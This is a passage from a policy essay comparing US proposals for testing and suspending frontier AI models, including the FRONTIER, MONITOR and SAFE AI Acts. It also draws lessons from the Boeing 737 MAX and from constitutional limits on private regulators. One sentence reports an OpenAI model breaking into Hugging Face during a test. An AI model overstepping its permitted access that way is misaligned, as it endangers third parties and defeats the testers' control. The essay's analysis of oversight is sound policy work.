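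Voters can remove a government that inspects badly, but only if they find out. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was keeping the details of its own testing scheme secret. The FRONTIER Act would at least require developers to publish redacted reports from private verifiers. Government inspection needs a similar publication rule to be accountable.

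### Federal testing in late 2026

The federal government already tests frontier models, mostly by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) partners with developers to evaluate models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the center without an act of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models reach the public. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan observes that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI could finish only two evaluations in time, the other three models could be released without one. Khan suggests giving CAISI a short extension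 instead of automatically allowing the release.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test whether models are good at hacking before developers release them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes government access to models up to 30 days before release and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

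The government soon stopped a model without a licensing law. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock takes no firm view on whether the danger justified this, but objects that officials improvised with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

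That episode is a good argument for legislation, whether the inspectors are private or from the government. If government testers find a serious danger, they need a lawful and predictable way to act on it.

### The rival proposals

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would impose the strictest form of government control, requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model, but it relies on private verifiers for the assessments. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies.

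The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would give government the larger role in testing. Hashim and colleagues report that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require developers to limit how quickly their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could rule out fully automated AI research.

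The bill's sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described the bill's emergency powers as "targeted" and its rules as a minimum that states could exceed. The secretary would get those powers almost at once, well before most of the inspection system existed, and in the meantime would have to decide whether to halt a model with no evaluators in place to provide the evidence they are supposed to supply.

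Anthropic's position has changed. In June, by Khan's account, it proposed a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. In October, Politico obtained a narrower draft bill the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let government block a model only for an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

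Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

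The power to block training matters because a model can do damage before its release, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face during a test. An inspection just before launch would come too late to prevent that kind of accident.

| Proposal | Who tests | What government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | National Security Agency leads voluntary tests of hacking ability | Nothing under the order itself |
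| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | Training, release or internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Any advanced model that lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | Risky training |

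Support for some power to block models now extends well beyond these papers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that combined this power with a legal duty of care for AI companies. The disagreement is increasingly about how bad things must get before government can act, and whose evidence it should use.

### How the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model

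Under the July FRONTIER Act, private verifiers assess developers and report their findings, but only the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model. The secretary can reject a verifier's warning or act without one.

In the earlier nerve agent example, the verifier concludes on June 1 that users can get around a safety filter and refers the matter by June 4. Suppose the secretary agrees on June 8 that the risk is imminent. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too urgent. The secretary then issues a provisional order, which could suspend the model or only restrict it, for instance by blocking chemistry questions from anonymous users.

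The developer has until June 18 to ask for a hearing. The secretary, or an official the secretary chooses, must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, so by July 18 at the latest. The provisional order expires on July 23, 45 days after it began. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written explanation of the facts and reasons. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

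Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for refusing to cooperate with a verifier. Anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order also covers modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its output, unless the secretary decides otherwise.

Developers would have little protection in the first 45 days. A court generally couldn't review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the order expire instead, no court would decide whether the evidence had justified it, though the developer could still bring a constitutional claim. A wrongful 45-day suspension could ruin a product launch. The bill does stop the secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts, and it requires notice to Congress within three days. A quick hearing before an independent judge would be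 fairer, and the suspension could stay in force until the judge ruled.

The secretary's expertise is a bigger concern. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. But this part of the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any methods, so a final order could be based on a verifier's word or on very little evidence.

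The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of June's improvised export controls, unless officials gave a different reason such as espionage. But if the secretary wrongly dismissed a warning, nobody else in the federal government could suspend the model on that ground.

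### Acting before the danger is imminent

Fathom, the main advocate of independent verification organizations, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants government to have more tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Suppose a verifier reports that a developer would probably not notice if someone stole its AI model. With no theft under way, the secretary would struggle to call the danger imminent, and if the developer refused to improve its security, officials would have no clear power to make it act.

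Bullock found the same weakness in the June draft. CAISI could have fined a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring what the auditor said. Bullock wanted Congress to grant the enforcement power explicitly, because courts have become skeptical of agencies that read such powers into vague laws.

The bill's loose definition of an imminent risk might let a bold secretary act sooner, but a company would challenge that reading and could easily win. A better law would let the Under Secretary order a specific fix by a specific date, with daily fines for missing it. A developer with poor security, for example, might get 60 days to restrict access to its model's weights. Officials could then reserve suspension for emergencies, and a developer that disagreed with an order could challenge it in court while keeping its product on the market.

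### Boeing and the 737 MAX

US aviation regulators have long delegated much of their inspection work, and the results should worry supporters of private verification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers act on the agency's behalf to approve parts of their own company's designs. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it had about 1,500 of these employees, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people.

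Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA specialists who decided what pilots needed to know didn't learn of the change. The FAA agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

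Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf were under pressure too. In a 2016 Boeing survey that US House investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

An independent verifier's staff don't work for the developer, so the Boeing case is strongest as an argument against letting companies certify themselves. But its lesson about late changes does apply to AI. A verifier may approve a model's safeguards and never hear that the developer later gave the model a new tool or more freedom to act. The FRONTIER Act's duty to correct earlier findings helps only if the verifier learns about the change.

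The FAA also had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, but didn't use it until three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already grounded the plane. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix. An AI law that gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers could fail in the same way, especially if the model earns billions of dollars and the evidence is much less clear.

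Public inspectors wouldn't have fully solved the problem either, because government employees can be too close to a company even when it doesn't pay them. House investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers in Boeing's favor.

The FAA's best defense of delegation was the cost of doing the work itself. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Inspecting frontier AI would take far fewer people. Even 40 inspectors for each of five developers would total only 200. The number could grow as developers release more versions, and Khan accepts that a mixture of public and private inspectors might then be reasonable.

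A sensible mixture would put a permanent government team inside every frontier developer. The team could hire private specialists for work it couldn't do well, such as laboratory tests of a model's biological advice, but would keep enough expertise to notice when a specialist was wrong. The FRONTIER Act instead gives private verifiers most of the direct contact with developers, so officials could end up in the FAA's position, relying on people who know far more about the product than they do.

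In 2020, Congress responded to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes by requiring the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and by penalizing managers who interfere with them. An AI law could copy both rules. The Under Secretary could approve the person who leads each assessment, and a developer that threatened that person's career could face a fine.

### Constitutional limits on private power

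The Constitution also limits how much power government can delegate to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for all of it, because private companies would have been regulating their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission set them. Under the resulting limit, called the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can advise and assist, but a public official must keep control.

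The Court applied this distinction again in 2025. It upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company estimates how much money the program needs, because the Federal Communications Commission decides how much to collect.

A case against FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerages, shows how courts may limit the power of private regulators. FINRA accused a small brokerage, Alpine Securities, of violating an earlier order and began a fast procedure to expel it. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, could review the case. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that Alpine would probably win its argument that expulsion before SEC review gave a private body unsupervised government power. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but let FINRA continue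 its hearing.

The July FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe by this standard. A verifier can criticize a developer and refer a problem to officials, but it can't fine the company or suspend its model. California's voluntary law is even safer because a developer can ignore the verifiers altogether.

The MONITOR Act could be more vulnerable, depending on how officials used it. If a regulator studied each private assessment and made its own decision about release, the system would resemble those the Supreme Court has accepted. But if the regulator simply rejected every model that a verifier rejected, a developer could argue, much as Alpine did, that a private company had shut down its business without real government review. An appeal to the regulator before the rejection did lasting damage would greatly reduce that risk.

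The same problem would arise if Congress answered Fathom's criticism by giving legal force to every fix a verifier recommends. An official should review each fix and take responsibility for ordering it. This would make the law easier to defend in court, but officials would need much of the expertise they were supposed to avoid needing by delegating.

### Private standards and democratic consent

A scheme that satisfies the courts can still leave too much to unelected people. Khan's main concern is measurement, because whoever defines the benchmark for a danger largely decides what counts as dangerous. In the self-harm example, a verifier would have chosen the number that defined "almost never", the phrase voters would have approved.

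The July FRONTIER Act would require public notice and comment for the Under Secretary's regulations. But a verifier's plan, which includes its benchmarks and methods, isn't a regulation, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. The public could therefore comment on the rules for judging plans without seeing the tests used to decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary could publish each plan, leaving out the test questions, and take comments before granting a license.

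Supporters can fairly reply that the United States already relies on many privately written standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting rules for listed companies. But it publishes its proposals for comment, and the SEC can override it. AI verifiers would need similar openness and supervision to claim the same legitimacy, particularly because AI failures could kill people, which accounting errors rarely do.

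Government testing doesn't by itself prevent industry influence. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measurements with the companies it measures, and Khan warns that this could give industry preferences the authority of a government judgment. Officials need developers' help because much of the expertise is inside those companies, but they can publish the resulting methods, have outsiders check them, and keep the final decision for themselves. The SAFE AI Act's government-set standards would make it clearer where that decision is made than the FRONTIER Act does, but officials would still have to explain to the public how much risk they had chosen to accept.
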